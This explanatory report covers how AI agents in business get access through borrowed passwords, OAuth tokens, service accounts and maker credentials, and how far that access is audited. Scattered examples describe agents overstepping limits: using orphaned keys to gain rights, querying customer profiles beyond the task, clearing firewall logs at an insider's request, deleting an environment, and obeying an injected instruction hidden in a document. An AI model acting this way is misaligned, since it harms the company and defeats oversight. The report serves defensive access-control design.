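# AI agents in business provisioning, procurement and customer service: how they get their access and how far they are overseen

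## How businesses controlled access before AI agents

Identity and access management controls who may use a company's systems and what each user may do in them. Companies built it for their staff and ordinary programs, but they now also let AI agents (software in which a language model chooses the actions) open accounts, buy goods and answer customers. An agent often uses inherited access, meaning an account, token or permission that somebody first set up for a person or another application. What the agent can do therefore depends a good deal on how the company granted access before it started using agents.

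### A laptop and an account

Suppose a company hires a sales representative. Before her first day, a clerk in human resources (HR) enters her name, job and start date in the HR system. The clerk can create that record but do little else. In the set-up Microsoft describes for Entra, its identity software, a provisioning program then reads the HR record, which serves as the source of authority, and creates a user account for her in the company's directory. The program needs its own login to read HR data, so an administrator has already set one up. (For Workday, an HR product, Microsoft's guide calls this login the "integration system user".) Another automatic task generates a temporary passcode and emails it to her manager.

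On her first morning, a new sales employee fills in a form to request a laptop and an account in the customer database. At this point she has only the right to ask. Her manager has the right to approve the request and its cost, a buyer in the purchasing department has the right to order the laptop from a supplier, and an IT technician has the right to register it and install the company's software when it arrives. For the database, a directory administrator adds her to the "sales" group. The provisioning program detects the change and creates her account through SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management), a standard for creating, updating and removing accounts across systems. The administrator and the program also use rights that she does not have. The same rights exist in small companies, but one person holds several of them.

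### Who holds access, and how they lose it

Employees' access depends on their jobs, and Microsoft sorts the changes into joiner, mover and leaver events. A joiner gets an account and the groups that go with the post. A mover, such as Microsoft's example of someone going from Sales to Marketing, has to give up the old rights and receive new ones. When somebody leaves, the software can disable the account, remove its groups and licences, and later delete it. A mover's old rights are easy to overlook, because a new marketer will complain about being unable to open the marketing files but has little reason to report still having access to the sales files. Microsoft's *Configure lifecycle workflows for workforce identities* rates the effort of automating these changes as high because HR, IT and the identity team have to coordinate.

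Administrator access is the right to create accounts, change permissions or alter the settings of a system. The technician has it for laptops and the directory administrator has it for groups. These people are usually also employees, and another administrator adds this right to their ordinary access and should remove it when their job changes. Administrator access deserves separate treatment because its holder can grant more access, and one with too many rights can even create accounts for employees who do not exist.

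An administrator registers an application with the directory, or with the service it needs to reach, gives it an account or a secret key, and grants it certain rights, sometimes over the whole company's data. The access ends when the key expires or when somebody remembers to withdraw it, and no HR event prompts anyone to do so. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites an analysis of 27 million non-human identities, such as these application accounts, in businesses, which found 144 of them for every human one. That count covers all kinds of software, and agents are a recent addition to it.

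### The basic terms

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defined two of the central terms in access control. To authenticate is to verify the identity of whoever makes a request, and to authorize is to grant that person or program access to something. A sales representative's password authenticates her, but she also needs authorization to export the whole customer list.

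Their own example was an airline, where a reservations clerk may make bookings, and may cancel them for passengers whose names he can supply. A boarding clerk may also print the passenger list for his own flights. The airline might withhold that right from reservations staff, so that a police request for the list reaches the correct level of management. A role is a set of rights that goes with a job, whoever does it.

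The identity provider is the central service that signs a company's users in and confirms their identity to other applications. The representative signs in once in the morning and can then use the customer database and the expenses system without a separate password for each. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, recommends the same arrangement for the services that agents use because it lets IT administrators set policy in one place.

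Programs identify themselves with service accounts and API keys. A service account is an account that belongs to a program, like the one the provisioning program used to read the HR system. An API (application programming interface) is the set of requests that a service accepts from other software, and an API key is a secret string that a program sends with those requests. A web shop might send a key to a courier's system to book a collection, and anyone who copied that key could book collections too.

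An access token is a digital credential that lets its holder call a service, within stated limits, until it expires or somebody revokes it. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), an internet standard for such tokens, gives the example of a woman who wants a printing service to print photos that she keeps on another site. Under the older method, she would give the printing service her password, which it had to store and which gave it far more access to the photo site than the job required. She could shut it out only by changing the password, which also shut out every other service that relied on it. With OAuth, she signs in to a server that the photo site trusts, and that server issues the printing service a token. The token's scope is the list of things it allows, such as reading photos but not deleting them. The standard also covers a program that requests a token on its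 own behalf, with no user involved, under an arrangement made earlier.

Saltzer and Schroeder proposed least privilege, a rule security staff still cite. It gives a user or program only the access its task needs. A customer service representative, for example, needs her customers' records but not the payroll. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes the rule in its catalogue of security controls and applies it to both users and "processes acting on behalf of users", a phrase that fits AI agents well. Standing access is permission that stays in force whether or not a task needs it. For example, an administrator who resets two passwords a week may be able to reset any password in the company at any time.

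Separation of duties means that no single person or program may both request and approve a sensitive action, so a dishonest employee needs an accomplice. This rule is why the representative cannot approve her own laptop. NIST also applies it to security staff, saying that those who administer access should not also administer the audit of it.

### What the controls took for granted

Companies have never followed least privilege very closely. The *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), which the authorization software company Oso produced with the security company Cyera, covered 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions. It found that workers used 4% of their permissions over 90 days. Both companies sell remedies for this problem, and their data come from firms that already pay for tools to manage access, so the figure is not a reliable average for all businesses. It also includes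 people who did nothing in the application concerned. Workers who took some action used 17% of the permissions available to them, which is a better guide to how much access a working employee leaves unused. The unused permissions still matter, since 31% of workers could modify or delete sensitive data.

Companies could tolerate the gap because an employee gets through a limited number of records in a day, goes home in the evening, and mostly has no reason to look at the rest. Her manager can also ask why she exported the customer list, and she could lose her job. Saltzer and Schroeder called the holder of an authorization the "unit of accountability", and when the holder is an employee, the log entry can be traced to a person.

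An ordinary program works fast and nobody can question it in that way, but it does only what its programmers wrote. The provisioning program may have permission to read every field in the HR system, but it reads the same six every night. Its code limits it far more than its permissions do, and an engineer can read that code. South points out that conventional software acts on clicks, form entries and menu choices, each of which leaves a clear record of what the user wanted. *AgentDID* (2026), which proposes a new identity system for agents, says the older systems also assume that sessions last a long time and that a central authority controls permissions.

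These assumptions were never guaranteed to hold. Employees do steal data, programs have bugs, and Saltzer and Schroeder were already warning that an intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user. But the assumptions held often enough for companies to leave permissions broad.

### What an AI agent changes

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with limited human direction. A tool is anything the model can call on to act outside itself, such as a database query or a function that places an order. Official definitions are similar. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST draft, also stresses autonomous decisions and limited supervision. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber-security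 agencies from five countries, lists an agent's usual parts as a model, tools, outside data, memory and some way of planning. A program that has a model summarise each complaint and then always files the summary in the same folder is not an agent, because the model chooses no action.

Now give an agent the laptop request. The representative writes "I need the same set-up as Tom". The agent looks up Tom, orders the laptop he has and copies his groups to her account. No programmer wrote those steps down. If Tom has worked in three departments and kept the rights from all of them, she now has them too. (A human administrator might have made the same mistake, but might also have asked.)

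The assumption about programs fails for agents because the same instruction can lead an agent to different actions on different occasions. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that a credential can verify what an agent is but can't guarantee what it will do. The six agencies give a hypothetical example in which a company has given an agent that installs security patches broad write access to the file system. A malicious insider who is not in the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both. A conventional patch installer with the same permissions could not have acted on the request about the logs.

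The assumptions about people do not hold for agents either. Speed is the obvious difference, though Oso gives no measurement to support its figure of hundreds of actions per second, which fits a fleet of agents better than a single agent that has to wait for its model between steps. Most discussions of speed seem to me to pay too little attention to unused permissions. These matter more than speed because an agent pursuing a goal has a reason to try any access that might help.

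*Correction to the last sentence above, which I garbled: it should read "The unused permissions matter more, because an agent in pursuit of a goal has a reason to try whatever access might help."*

Computer Weekly's *When your biggest security risk has never signed a contract* describes an agent that reconciles accounts, finds an error it cannot explain, and queries the profiles of wealthy customers to look for the cause. The article treats this as a gap that no configuration would close, which seems too strong. The task called for access to ledgers and a table of discrepancies, and the agent could query the profiles only if somebody had given it more access than the task needed.

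An agent will also produce an answer when asked why it did something, but it cannot lose a job, and the log may not show that an agent acted. When an agent uses a person's credentials, every later log attributes the action to that person, according to *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026). South calls this impersonation, as opposed to delegation, in which the record names both the user and the agent. An agent also doesn't join, change roles or leave as an employee does, so Microsoft ties it to a human sponsor. Of the 14 built-in lifecycle templates Microsoft lists, two transfer an agent's sponsorship when its sponsor leaves or changes role.

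Specialists disagree about how much of the existing access controls to keep for AI agents. Otsuka and colleagues want a new design from first principles because they think no extension of human identity systems will be adequate. South finds that existing OAuth methods work well when an agent stays inside one company and works synchronously with its user, but may fall short when it crosses company boundaries or acts for several people at once. The six agencies want companies to manage agents within their established security frameworks, but acknowledge that governance for human actors does not always transfer to agents.

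For agents inside a business, South's position looks the most accurate. If an agent has its own credential, a service can authenticate it much as it would any other program. Authorization is harder, because permissions were always broader than the tasks they were granted for, and habit, fear of dismissal or fixed code kept people and programs from going beyond those tasks. Booth and colleagues leave open how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need. Permissions can also be too coarse to allow only the necessary actions. As *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* notes, a network rule that lets an agent reach the payments system does not determine which payments it may make.

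The difficulty differs across three kinds of work. Provisioning means creating accounts, granting access and setting up devices and systems, and an agent that does it needs some administrator access. Procurement means choosing suppliers and buying goods and services, and an agent that does it can commit the company's money. In customer service, an agent answers customers and may look up or change their accounts, taking requests from people the company does not employ. It is often a shared agent, with one set of permissions for everyone it serves.

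## How an agent comes to act with an employee's access

An AI agent that works for one employee usually has to open the same files and applications as that employee, and the quickest way to arrange this is to let it use the employee's access. Suppose a sales representative wants an agent to find the customers whose contracts end next month and draft a renewal offer for each. She can already read the contracts and send the emails. She can often get the agent into those systems without asking IT, by giving it her password, running it on her own computer, letting it work in her browser, or clicking "allow" when prompted to connect it to an application.

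There are few good counts of how often agents act with an employee's access. Otsuka and colleagues repeat figures from an earlier source, in which 21.9% of organisations treated agents as separate identities and 45.6% ran them on shared API keys. They say the rest used credentials borrowed from people. That would be about a third of organisations, but the two percentages may come from different questions.

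### The employee hands over her password

The representative enters her username and password in the agent's settings, and the agent uses them to sign in. If the password is for the company's identity provider, the agent can use every application she reaches through single sign-on, including the one with her payslips as well as the customer database. If the company requires a second factor, such as a code from her phone, she has to supply that too. Because the password is correct, the application records the sign-in as hers. An unfamiliar network address or unusual timing of requests might suggest that someone or something else is using her account, but nothing in the sign-in itself identifies an agent.

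The employee can end the agent's access by changing the password, or an administrator can end it by disabling her account. Some applications keep an existing session open for a while after either step.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, describes giving agents personal and company credentials as a common pattern, although OAuth exists largely to avoid this. The post draws on public comments and conversations with the industry, which are good evidence that specialists keep encountering the practice but don't reliably show how widespread it is.

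Sometimes software on the agent's side asks the user for a password. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to tools and data, has a feature called elicitation that lets software ask the user for more information during a task. Software can use it for harmless questions, such as which quarter the user means, but also to request passwords. NIST notes a warning in the protocol against using elicitation for sensitive information. South describes an extension that sends the user to a trusted web page to enter such details, so that they do not pass through the agent's software.

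### The agent runs on her computer

An operating system normally gives a program the rights of whoever started it. An agent on the representative's laptop can therefore read her documents, run her other programs and use the connections they have saved. NIST lists software development, presentations and spreadsheets as typical uses of such agents. She never gives the agent a password, because it works inside an account that is already open. Outside services receive its requests from her usual machine with her usual credentials. The IT department has trouble even keeping a list of the agents that staff have installed.

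Closing the program stops the agent, and disabling the employee's account stops most of what it could do elsewhere. But disabling the account does not disable API keys and tokens, which people often leave in plain text in configuration files, notes and logs. According to NIST, local agents encourage this habit. If a colleague once sent her a key for the billing system, she has probably forgotten it, but the agent can find and use it, and the key will still work after she leaves the company. NIST warns that an agent pursuing a goal may find such orphaned credentials and gain more rights through them, even if its own authorization is narrow.

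### The agent works in a signed-in browser

After an employee signs in to a website, the site usually stores a session cookie in her browser. The browser sends this small piece of data back with each request so that she does not have to sign in again. It does the same when an agent controls the browser, so the agent can open any site where she is signed in and press any button she could press.

When an agent works in the representative's browser, the website receives its clicks as part of her session. South considers it nearly impossible to tell the agent's actions from the user's, and adds that the agent bypasses the controls companies place on APIs. If the purchasing department bars agents from its API but the representative can submit a purchase request through a web form, an agent in her browser can submit one too. No token limits the agent to reading, because the session was meant for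 a person and carries all her rights on that site.

The access ends when someone signs out, the session expires or an administrator terminates the session. Closing the window stops the agent but may leave the session valid.

### The employee clicks "allow"

The OAuth method gives the agent its own credentials. An application shows the representative a screen listing the permissions the agent requests, such as reading her contacts and sending email in her name. If she agrees, the application's authorization server, which issues its tokens, sends the agent an access token limited to those permissions. The server may also send a refresh token, which lets the agent get new access tokens when she is not there.

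Of the four methods, only this one reliably lets the application block the agent from actions that the employee herself may take. The application can also tell the agent's requests apart from hers, because the agent's maker has registered the agent as a client with an identifier.

McGuinness (2026) explains in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft standard, that the client identifier does not reliably show which agent made a request, because many agents can operate behind a single registration. The scope may also be less restrictive than expected. SC Media reports that most organisations grant broad access at the start, because asking the user again for each new right is disruptive. That incentive is plausible, but the article relies on an interview with one identity company, which is weak evidence for what most organisations do.

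The access ends when the tokens expire, or when the representative or an administrator withdraws her consent in the application. Until then, anyone who copies a bearer token, the usual kind, can use it. NIST explains that a service accepts such a token without proof that the sender is its rightful holder.

### Why the sign-in log may have no record of the consent

When an employee connects an agent, the connection may well be missing from the identity provider's log, where the company would naturally look for it.

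Say the representative signs in to a wiki and a chat application through the identity provider. An agent in the wiki requests access to her chat history. The chat application must identify her before asking for her consent, so it sends her browser to the identity provider, which logs a sign-in to chat. She clicks "allow", and the chat application's own authorization server issues a token to the wiki. The identity provider takes no part in that last step, so its log contains an ordinary sign-in to chat and nothing about the wiki. When the agent reads her messages overnight, it presents the token, and the identity provider has no sign-in to log.

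Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026) write in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* that the direct connection between the two applications "is not visible to the IdP", meaning the identity provider. SC Media gives a fuller account, but its source is also Aaron Parecki, so the two accounts are largely not independent. Parecki directs identity standards at Okta, which sells an identity provider and promotes Cross App Access, a remedy that routes these grants through the identity provider.

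The mechanism follows from which server issues the token, so it does not depend on his word. The article's separate claim that most applications give their administrators no view of the agents they have admitted does need evidence, and the article has no count. The gap also does not exist everywhere. If an application lets the company's identity provider issue its tokens, as South recommends for the services that agents use, the grant passes through the provider and can appear in its log.

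### How one token becomes another

The representative's agent may hold a token for one service and need to call another that does not accept it. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), which engineers usually call RFC 8693, sets out a standard way to exchange the first token for a second.

1. The agent collects a subject token, which identifies the representative. It may add an actor token, which identifies the agent itself.
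2. It sends these to the authorization server, usually with the name of the service it wants to reach and the scope it wants. It should also authenticate itself, because otherwise anyone with a stolen token could trade it for others.
3. The server validates the tokens and applies the company's policy. The subject token may contain a "may_act" field that names a party entitled to act for the representative, and the server can check the agent against it.
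4. The server refuses, or issues a new token. If the scope differs from the one the agent requested, the server has to tell it so.
5. The agent sends the new token with its request to the second service.

Without an actor token, the result can only be impersonation, in which the new token names the representative alone. With one, the server may issue a token that names both parties, but its policy decides whether it does. Here are two invented tokens for the same request, without their dates and signatures. Under impersonation:

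```json
{
  "aud": "customer-database",
  "scope": "contacts.read",
  "sub": "maria.lopez"
}
```

Under delegation:

```json
{
  "aud": "customer-database",
  "scope": "contacts.read",
  "sub": "maria.lopez",
  "act": { "sub": "renewals-agent" }
}
```

The "aud" field names the service that should accept the token. The "sub" (subject) field names the person whose rights the token carries, and the "act" (actor) field names whoever is using those rights.

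Suppose an auditor finds that somebody read 6,000 contacts on a Sunday night. From the impersonation token, she can tell that the request used Maria Lopez's rights and was limited to reading contacts, but not whether Maria or an agent sent it. Under Jones and colleagues' definition of impersonation, the impersonator is indistinguishable from the other person within the rights concerned. If the authorization server kept a record of the exchange, she could try to match the times, but the standard does not require anyone outside the exchange to know that it took place.

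She can see from the delegation token that the renewals agent made the request on Maria's authority. She can now look for other requests by the same agent and ask Maria what she told it to do. She still can't tell from the token whether Maria wanted all 6,000 contacts, because a token does not contain the instruction. She can also identify the agent only if the customer database copied the "act" field into its log. If the database logs only the subject, the log entry is the same for both tokens.

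Both tokens have the same scope, so delegation does not in itself give the agent less access than impersonation. But it lets the database distinguish the agent from Maria and apply a stricter rule to agents than to her.

Longer chains are harder to audit. In an example from McGuinness, Alice asks an agent to book a business trip, and the request passes to a travel company whose booking tool completes it. Alice remains the subject throughout, but the actor changes from the agent to the booking tool. A token can still list the agent in its "act" field as an earlier actor. The exchange standard requires a service to ignore earlier actors when it decides whether to grant access. McGuinness adds that repeating earlier actors' names does not mean the issuer has authenticated them, so an auditor should treat the names as leads to check.

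His draft would also require each actor entry to identify the issuer or namespace behind the actor's name, since two companies might each have a "renewals-agent". It recommends a label for the kind of actor, such as an AI agent, because readers can't tell from the name alone whether it belongs to a program or a person. The draft is still one author's proposal, and in practice, according to South, agents often still impersonate their users.

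### The access employees leave unused

Suppose the representative has permission to open 1,000 folders on the company's shared drive and opens 40 of them over three months. The other 960, which she has never opened, contain finished projects, other teams' drafts and perhaps some salary reviews that HR saved in the wrong place.

An employee asks her agent what discount the company usually gives to hospitals. The agent searches all 1,000 folders she is allowed to open, 25 times as many as she used, because the drive checks only her permissions. If a salary review mentions a hospital contract, a passage from it may appear in the agent's answer or in a draft email to a customer. The agent has done what she asked and stayed within her permissions. She always had access to these folders, but until now somebody would have had to search them by hand.

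Oso, whose study with Cyera is the source of the widely repeated claim that 96% of permissions go unused, distinguishes two ways to measure such a case. "Permission usage" measures whether a worker used an ability at all. The representative was allowed to open folders and did, so her permission usage is 100%. "Resource access" counts the items she touched, here 40 out of 1,000, or 4%. The study's headline figure, that workers used only 4% of their permissions, measures permission usage, so it matches the 4% in the invented example only by coincidence. The study's nearest equivalent to the example is its finding that, over 90 days, workers touched 9% of the sensitive data they could access.

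To get these figures, the two companies compared workers' permissions with what those workers did, and examined how businesses had configured their applications. Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) reports that in most applications only 4 workers in 100 took any action. Those active workers used 17% of their permissions. Multiplying the two gives less than 1%, so the headline figure of 4% of permissions used must average over workers or applications in some other way. Cyera's summary also lists 13% of the workforce as able to reach regulated data and 31% as able to modify or delete it, which cannot both be true. In Oso's version, the 31% refers to sensitive data in general.

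How much of this risk applies to an agent depends on how it got access. A token for the customer database doesn't let an agent use the twenty other applications that the representative never opens, but her single sign-on password may let it use all of them. The 96% figure therefore describes the risk of a shared password much better than the risk of a narrow token.

Excess access often comes from the way companies grant it. Oso found that static profiles, fixed bundles of permissions that companies rarely revisit, governed more than 80% of access. In Salesforce, a widely used customer database, a permission called "View All Data" overrides the rules on who may see which records. An agent acting with the access of an employee who has this permission can read every record in the company's Salesforce system, whatever task it was given.

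Neither company measured any agents. Oso's chart compares a team that reads 9% of its records in 90 days with an agent that reads 100% in seconds, but Oso labels the comparison as illustrative. The data show that there is a lot of access for an agent to find, but how much of it real agents use is unknown.

Oso has a commercial interest in measuring excess permissions. In *We Finally Measured How Broken Permissions Are*, its chief executive, Graham Neray, writes that he had wanted such a figure for years so that Oso could show customers the excess in their systems and help them reduce it. As evidence that harm has already begun, he cites an engineer at Amazon's cloud business who asked the company's coding agent, Kiro, to fix a minor bug. By his account, the agent deleted and recreated the environment, causing a thirteen-hour outage. He does not say whose credentials the agent held. He also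 cites a state-sponsored group that used an agent to attack about thirty organisations from outside, but that case has little to do with inherited access.

In *The 96% Blind Spot* (2026), Oso's press release for the study, Neray argues that the average company is almost certainly worse than the security-minded ones in the sample. That is plausible, but companies may also buy security tools because their access is poorly managed, and the study had no comparison group.

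Oso says that to its knowledge nobody had measured this before, though Microsoft had published similar figures for cloud infrastructure. Microsoft's *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* found that people and programs used 1% of their permissions there, and its *2024 State of Multicloud Security Risk Report* put the share at 2% for 2023. Cloud infrastructure is a different kind of system, and Microsoft, like Oso, sells a permissions product. Since all three vendor reports agree, it is reasonable to believe that most permissions go unused, but not to rely on any particular percentage.

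### Whether an agent should use its user's access at all

There are reasonable arguments for letting an agent use a representative's account. The agent should lose its access when she loses hers, and HR will know when she leaves. The agent also has a clear owner who can answer for it. It cannot show her a document that she is not allowed to see, whereas an agent with wider permissions could. South recommends keeping an agent's permissions consistent with those of the people who will read its output, and using the reader's own access is the simplest way to do that.

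The promise about departure holds best for passwords and browser sessions, because an administrator who disables the account blocks any new sign-in. It is less certain for tokens. SC Media notes that the application, rather than the identity provider, decides how long a token lasts, and an application that has not been notified of her departure may continue to accept it. Jones and colleagues say that exchanging one token for another creates no tight link between the two, so cancelling the first does not generally cancel the second. The new tokens in their examples last a minute or an hour, which would limit the damage. The billing key in the configuration file is not connected to her account, so disabling the account does not affect it.

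Even when the access ends with her employment, it usually ends far too late. The renewal offers take an afternoon, but she may stay for six years. NIST observes that companies often run short-lived agents without realising that the agents' credentials should be equally short-lived.

When an agent uses an employee's access, the log records the employee's name but not whether the employee or the agent acted. NIST objects that this undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who carried out a transaction so that they cannot credibly deny it, which matters particularly for payments and health records. Suppose a buyer's account approves an order for €40,000 and she says that her agent did it without asking. Neither she nor the company can prove whether that is true. Stolen passwords always made such disputes possible, but they were exceptional. When staff routinely let agents use their accounts,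 such denials become common and are quite often correct.

NIST recommends that each agent have its own identifier and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates it. The objection is therefore to sharing credentials, and the agent can still be linked to a responsible person. A delegation token largely meets this objection because it keeps Maria in the "sub" field as the owner and identifies the agent separately.

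An agent using an employee's access is permitted to do no more than she is, but this limit gives little protection if she can open 1,000 folders and needs only 40. NIST also objects to broad access, because an agent may use tools or data that nobody anticipated. Asking her to approve each step is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because people who see too many prompts begin to click "allow" without reading.

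There is therefore a strong case for giving the agent a narrow, short-lived token that names both Maria and the agent, rather than her password. This argument does not cover an agent that works for a whole team. In a shared chat channel, the agent takes requests from people with different permissions, and South knows of no popular protocol that supports this. If the agent uses one member's access, everyone else in the channel can ask it for whatever that member is allowed to see.

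## How an agent comes to act with an application's or administrator's access

An agent that works for a whole team has no obvious employee account to use, and an agent that starts overnight has nobody present to sign in. A company can solve both problems by giving the agent the kind of credentials it issues to software, or by letting it use an administrator's. The agent's access then no longer depends on who makes the request.

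### A service account

Suppose the sales department wants an agent that checks every night which contracts are about to end and drafts the renewal letters. An administrator creates a service account for the agent in the customer database, gives the account some rights, and stores its secret where the agent's software can read it. The agent uses the secret to get a token in its own name, so the database can log "renewals-agent" beside every record the agent opens.

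This gives clearer records than a borrowed password does, because Maria Lopez's name no longer appears on work she did not do. But choosing the agent's rights is hard, because the administrator can't list in advance everything that forty salespeople will ask it to do. If she has to guess, she will probably grant more rights than it needs.

Microsoft says that since 18 March 2026 Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, has automatically created an identity in Entra for each new agent unless the company opted out. Microsoft's *App registration, agent identities, and authentication for Copilot Studio* explains that an agent uses its identity to authenticate to services and to channels such as Teams. Some older agents still authenticate through service principals, Entra's term for the accounts of applications. Agents from Agent Builder, a separate tool in Microsoft 365 Copilot, have no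 such identity. Even an agent with its own identity may open customer records with a person's credentials, because its builder chooses the credentials for each tool separately.

### A long-lived API key

Pasting a long-lived API key or token into the agent's settings is often the fastest way to get a trial working, according to NIST, and a successful trial can easily become the permanent arrangement. A key does not prove who is using it. NIST also describes keys as giving "broad, unscoped access", which is a little too sweeping because some services let an administrator restrict a key. If the key can't be restricted, a company cannot let an agent read invoices without also letting it issue refunds. A long-lived token can at least carry a scope, which limits what the agent can do.

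Staff also reuse keys. If the sales agent, the support agent and a nightly backup all use the same key, the log may not show which one acted, and the company cannot block one without stopping all three. The figure for shared keys that Otsuka and colleagues repeat suggests that the practice is common.

Access can remain broad even after a company switches from keys to OAuth. NIST observes that companies with modern authorization systems still grant broad roles, partly because of old technology and partly because of "entitlements creep", the gradual build-up of rights that nobody removes.

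### One approval for the whole company

When an employee clicks "allow", she normally gives an agent access to things she can open herself, but an administrator can often approve an application once for everybody. With Drift, a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers, an administrator authorizes the connection to Salesforce, and visitors who later use the chat don't have to approve anything. To reconnect Drift to Salesforce, according to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the administrator opens the integration settings, clicks "Connect Account", logs in to Salesforce and authorizes the connection.

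What such a connection can access depends on its scope and on the account the administrator logged in with. Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that used Drift, had a separate user account for it and advises other companies not to use admin accounts for vendors. An administrator in a hurry may still log in with her own account, and the connection may then be able to read whatever she can.

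### The builder's own credentials

In Microsoft Copilot Studio, the person who builds an agent, called the maker, chooses whose credentials each tool uses. With end-user credentials, the agent asks each user to sign in to the service and then acts with that user's rights. With maker-provided credentials, it acts with the maker's rights for every user. Microsoft warns that users might then retrieve data or carry out actions that only the maker's account permits. Copilot Studio allows both options by default, but an administrator can restrict the choice.

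Microsoft advises builders to supply their own credentials only for low-risk tools or where access is implicit, such as looking up a weather forecast or the support team's phone number for a postcode. It recommends using the user's credentials for data that only certain people may see.

Builders have practical reasons to ignore this advice. Duffy (2026) describes one on Microsoft's support forum. He wanted an agent to answer colleagues' questions with data from ServiceNow, a system that companies use for IT and other service requests. He thought his own read-only access was sufficient, so he wanted the agent to use it. A co-worker showed him the maker-provided option, and it worked. This was reasonable to want, since his colleagues could get answers without each needing ServiceNow access. But unless the tool itself restricts the queries, anyone who can chat with the agent can now ask for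 whatever Duffy can read.

Read-only access at least prevents changes. Obsidian Security, which sells security software, gives a hypothetical example in which an administrator builds an agent for a sales team and connects it to Salesforce with admin credentials. A user with no access to the customer database could then have the agent export it, and the log would record an authorized export. Copilot Studio's default settings would permit this.

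A tool that signs in as its builder also tends to gain and lose access as she does. If she moves from sales to finance and gains access to the ledgers, any tool that uses her account in that system may be able to read them too. When she leaves and the company disables her account, the tool will eventually stop working, which gives her old team a reason to want the account kept open.

An administrator can turn off maker-provided credentials for a whole environment, Microsoft's term for a separate workspace. Every tool in it then immediately switches to end-user credentials, and stored API keys are also ruled out. Each tool call then needs a live user's sign-in, so agents that run on a schedule fail. A Microsoft notice reposted by itelio announced a preview, planned for 30 July 2026, of background agents that run on end-user credentials. This would give builders less reason to lend agents their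 own credentials, but the agents would use employees' access while the employees were away.

### Agents inside business software

Some business software has built-in agents, and the customer doesn't have to create credentials for them. The agents work on customer data that the vendor already holds to run the product. Clari/Salesloft, for example, has agents that research accounts, personalise emails and summarise deals, using records its software has copied from the customer's Salesforce system.

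When Salesforce disconnected Salesloft's products in 2025, Salesloft told customers that its agents would keep working on the data already copied. A customer that withdraws such a connection therefore stops new copying but has to ask the vendor to delete the data the software has stored.

### The shared agent as a confused deputy

Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when it acts for someone with narrower access rights than its own and uses its own rights where that person's should apply. This happens when the database checks whether the agent may open a record, but nothing checks whether the person who asked for the record may see it.

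Shared agents easily end up in this position. An article that the security company Wing Security contributed to The Hacker News gives the example of a company with about 1,000 employees. It lets a marketing agent read widely in Databricks, a data platform, so that people in several roles can use the agent. A new employee with deliberately limited permissions asks the agent to analyse why customers leave. The answer includes sensitive details about particular customers that the employee could not have opened directly, and the log attributes the query to the agent.

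Wing sells monitoring for this problem and does not name the company, so the case only illustrates the mechanism. The article also claims that nobody had misconfigured anything, which is hard to accept, because somebody gave the agent more access than John had and let him use the agent without any check on his rights.

In an example with six systems, A to F, Maria may read A and B, so her set is U = {A, B}. A shared agent may read the first five, so its set is G = {A, B, C, D, E}.

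If the systems check only the agent's rights, Maria can reach all of G through it. She gains C, D and E, which nobody decided to give her. If a second check covers her own rights, she can reach only what is in both sets, the intersection U ∩ G = {A, B}. The result for Maria and two colleagues is:

| User | May read directly | Can reach through the agent if only its rights count | Can reach through the agent if the sets are intersected |
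|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | A, B | A, B, C, D, E | A, B |
| Tom | B, F | A, B, C, D, E | B |
| A temporary worker | nothing | A, B, C, D, E | nothing |

In Tom's case, the intersection limits the agent as well as the user. He can open F himself, but the agent cannot open it for him. Without the intersection, Tom could reach all six systems, five through the agent and F directly.

A company can apply the rule in two ways. The agent can use each user's own credentials, as with Copilot Studio's end-user option, and the systems then check the user's permissions as usual. Or the agent can keep its own credential and pass on the user's identity, so that another program can compare the agent's permissions with the user's before each request. That program needs current permissions for every user in every system, which few companies are likely to have in one place.

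Real permissions can also differ within a system. Maria and Tom may both be able to read system B but be allowed to see different customers in it, so a check that covers only whole systems would let each of them see the other's customers. The intersection also applies only to new requests. If all the agent's users share its memory, a passage it read for Tom last week can appear in an answer to Maria today.

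The intersection is the wrong rule for some tasks. Duffy's colleagues apparently had no access to ServiceNow, so their intersection with the agent would have been empty and the agent useless to them. If a company wants such people to have some of the answers, it can connect the agent through an account that reads only the records everyone may see. Provisioning is harder because a new employee who requests a database account has no right to create one, so the agent must use a right that she lacks. Comparing her rights with the agent's would block every such request, so the company has to check that somebody approved it.

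### The authorization envelope

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, give a formal version of the intersection rule. Their authorization envelope is the set of resources that an agent may use at a given moment, together with the conditions on that use. It is the intersection of three sets:

- the resources open to a user who has delegated authority to the agent;
- the resources in the area where the agent is currently working, such as a department or a project;
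- the resources that the delegation itself covers.

Suppose Maria gives an agent delegated access to system A only, for one hour, while it works on a project that covers A, B and C. The envelope is {A, B} ∩ {A, B, C} ∩ {A} = {A} during that hour and empty afterwards.

The agent's own set G does not appear in this calculation. Under Ibrahim and Li's rules, an agent has no rights except those that users delegate to it, which removes the wide standing access behind the confused deputy. It may pass some of its authority to a second agent, but the chain must start with a person. They prove that, if a company's permission model meets certain conditions, their rules let an agent use a resource only when all of the following hold:

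1. Some person already has that permission on the resource.
2. An unbroken chain of valid delegations leads from that person to the agent.
3. The agent has an active session in an area that includes the resource.

In the paper's example, an agent reads a design document containing a hidden instruction to publish the company's code. The agent may try to follow the instruction, but it has authority only to read documents, so the check blocks the attempt. This works only if every request goes through the check. An API key in a configuration file, for example, would let the agent bypass it.

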